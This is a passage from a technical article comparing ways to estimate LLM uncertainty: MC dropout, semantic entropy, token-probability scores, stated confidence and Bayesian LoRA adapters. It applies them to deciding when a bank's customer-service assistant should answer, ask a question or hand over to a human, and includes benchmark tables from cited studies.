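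They then combined the two kinds of randomness. The table gives the AUROC, as a percentage, for detecting wrong answers on the mathematics problems and on TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions.

| Model | Mathematics, sampling only | Mathematics, with noise | Trivia, sampling only | Trivia, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.5 | 82.7 | 77.4 | 78.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 65.9 | 72.5 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
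| Mistral-7B | 75.9 | 78.5 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 77.2 | 79.3 | 73.4 | 75.1 |

The gain was up to six points in mathematics but at most two on the trivia questions. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues suggest that uncertainty builds up over the many steps of a calculation. Many customer-service answers are short and factual, so the trivia results are probably the better guide. The experiment supports the general idea behind MC dropout, that disturbing a network reveals something its output probabilities don't, but not the Bayesian derivation, since the researchers chose the amount of noise by trying several values on validation data.

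### Comparing meanings

Semantic entropy deals with wording by grouping answers that mean the same thing. *SEReDeEP* (2025) describes a version that works by counting:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Use a language model to test whether each answer implies the other, for every pair.
3. Put answers that imply each other in the same group.
4. Take the share of answers in each group as its probability.
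5. Calculate the entropy of these probabilities.

If seven of ten answers give a fee of £5, two give £15 and one says the transfer is free, the semantic entropy is 0.80. If all ten give £5 in different words, the entropy is zero. The assistant could hand the first case to a human and answer the second itself. This method works with a closed model because it needs only the text of the answers.

The groups are not always clear, because one sentence can belong to several of them (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026, *Probabilities Are All You Need*). An example is "It costs £5, or nothing with a premium account". The entropy is also zero when every sample gives the same wrong answer, which is a more serious problem for escalation. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, try to catch such cases by using the raw scores from before the softmax, which the probabilities partly hide. In an example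 from Liang and colleagues, a small model's samples agreed on a wrong answer to a mathematics question, although its internal state indicated uncertainty.

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, tested 21 uncertainty methods on trivia, mathematics and programming tasks. Two methods, Deg and EigV, performed best overall. They also compare sampled answers, but measure how similar the answers are instead of sorting them into groups. The results varied with the task, so a different method might work best on a bank's own questions. Larger models also had lower uncertainty scores, so an operator who switches to a larger model would need to set a new threshold. In their survey of methods, Ou and colleagues list MC dropout as requiring full training and access to the model's weights, while Deg and EigV require neither.

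### Using the token probabilities alone

If the developer supplies token probabilities, an operator can skip the comparison of meanings. The simplest score is the negative log probability of the most likely answer. Nguyen and colleagues extend it to the K most probable answers, with probabilities p₁ to p_K in descending order:

score = −ln p_K − Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/p_K)

For two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.95. The entropy over all possible answers is at least the score, so a high score guarantees high entropy. With K = 1, the formula gives the simple score, which here is 0.51.

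They tested the scores by how well they separated right from wrong answers. The AUROC figures below are for TriviaQA.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Most likely answer only | Top K answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.690 | 0.812 | 0.841 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.682 | 0.684 | 0.802 |
| Falcon-11B | 0.592 | 0.668 | 0.668 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.724 | 0.765 | 0.765 |

The comparison probably understates how well semantic entropy works. Nguyen and colleagues generated the ten answers for it with a search method designed to produce varied answers, so the samples are a poor guide to what the model would usually write. They also tuned their own score on about 100 labelled questions for each combination of model and dataset. Still, the probability of a single answer did surprisingly well.

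*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), from JPMorganChase, also supports using a single pass. Its score uses the whole distribution of entropies across an answer's tokens, because an average can hide one very uncertain token, such as the amount of a fee. Over eight question-answering datasets and ten models, the score's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that need several samples. Similarly, in the earlier results for classifiers, a plain softmax score often matched 100 dropout passes.

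### Stated confidence

An operator can also prompt the model for a confidence score, for example from 0 to 100. This works with any model and takes only a few extra tokens. But Liang and colleagues cite evidence that language models are overconfident, so the operator would have to check the scores against labelled answers before using them in the cost rule.

The wording of an answer can also signal uncertainty. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) has a second model rate how confident a sentence sounds, regardless of whether it is true. "The fee is £5" would score higher than "I think the fee may be £5". However, one of the paper's scoring prompts gives the maximum score for decisiveness to an answer that avoids the question, such as "I don't know which episode you're referring to." An assistant that escalated only low-scoring answers would leave that customer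 without an answer.

### Bayesian adapters

Sampling and stated confidence both keep the model's weights fixed. Bayesian adapters are closer to Gal and Ghahramani's approach because they put a probability distribution over weights. To limit computation, they do this only for a small set of added weights.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune large models. The engineer freezes a layer's weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W₀ + BA. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W₀ has about 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the engineer trains only 65,536 new weights.

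BLoB replaces each number in A with a bell curve and learns its mean and standard deviation during fine-tuning, by variational inference. It answers a question by sampling A several times and averaging the predictions. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a shortcut, TFB, for adapters that are already trained. TFB adds random noise to A and searches for the largest amount that changes the loss on a set of examples by no more than a small tolerance, usually 0.3%.

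The proof that this search is equivalent to a form of variational inference assumes a prior centred on the trained weights, although a prior shouldn't depend on the training data. The engineer also chooses the tolerance, much like the dropout rate, and it determines how uncertain the model appears.

TFB saves time only if the company already has an adapter. On the largest dataset, TFB's search took 1,452 seconds, compared with 7,251 for training with BLoB. But training the ordinary adapter took 6,489 seconds, so a company without one would need slightly longer with TFB.

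Few recent studies compare MC dropout with these alternatives on the same task in a large language model. Shi and colleagues do so using Llama-3.1-8B, with ten samples for each sampling method. The first three columns of results are for ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The last column is for university chemistry questions, answered by models fine-tuned on easier science questions. Lower is better for every measure except accuracy.

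| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error, points | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error on chemistry, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 81.1% | 16.4 | 1.20 | 32.5 |
| MC dropout | 81.6% | 13.7 | 0.99 | 30.9 |
| Ensemble | 82.6% | 13.5 | 0.80 | 18.9 |
| BLoB | 82.3% | 5.4 | 0.51 | 16.7 |
| Ordinary adapter with TFB | 82.5% | 11.6 | 0.85 | 14.6 |

Dropout improved slightly on the ordinary adapter but barely helped on the unfamiliar chemistry questions. BLoB cut the calibration error on the science questions by two-thirds. These differences mostly concern the size of the probabilities. An operator who sets the threshold from labelled messages cares more about how well the probabilities rank the messages, which the study didn't measure separately. The model also chose from a short list of answers, so the task is closer to intent classification than to writing a reply.

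### Answering, asking or handing over

Most of these studies only measure how well a score detects wrong answers. A smaller group has the assistant act on its uncertainty. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes a progression from declining to answer, to finding out why the model is uncertain, to asking questions that would reduce the uncertainty.

*CLAIM* (2026) trains a model to choose between answering and asking a clarifying question. A separate program first estimates the model's uncertainty about each question in a collection, decides which ones need clarification and selects clarifying questions for them. A single model then learns from these examples to make the choice directly. MC dropout in an open model would suit this arrangement, because the extra passes would slow down only the preparation of the training data. But the system handles one message at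 a time and can't hand over to a person.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) studies assistants that carry out tasks in several steps. At each step, the model is prompted for its reasoning, its next action and several uncertainty ratings between 0 and 1. Some tasks deliberately lack necessary information and are labelled as such, so it is possible to test whether the ratings reflect the gap. The ratings are a form of stated confidence, so they need no extra passes, but they depend on how well the model can assess itself.

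*Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) tests that ability more directly by letting a model search for more documents, ask the user a question or work out the answer by reasoning. The test records whether the model chose the right option and how good its answer was afterwards. The models often misjudged the source of their uncertainty and asked unhelpful questions. When the documents were irrelevant, a model might ask the user to clarify a question that was already clear. A bank customer would then have to explain the problem again when the assistant should have looked elsewhere or called an employee. The test did not include the option of calling an employee.
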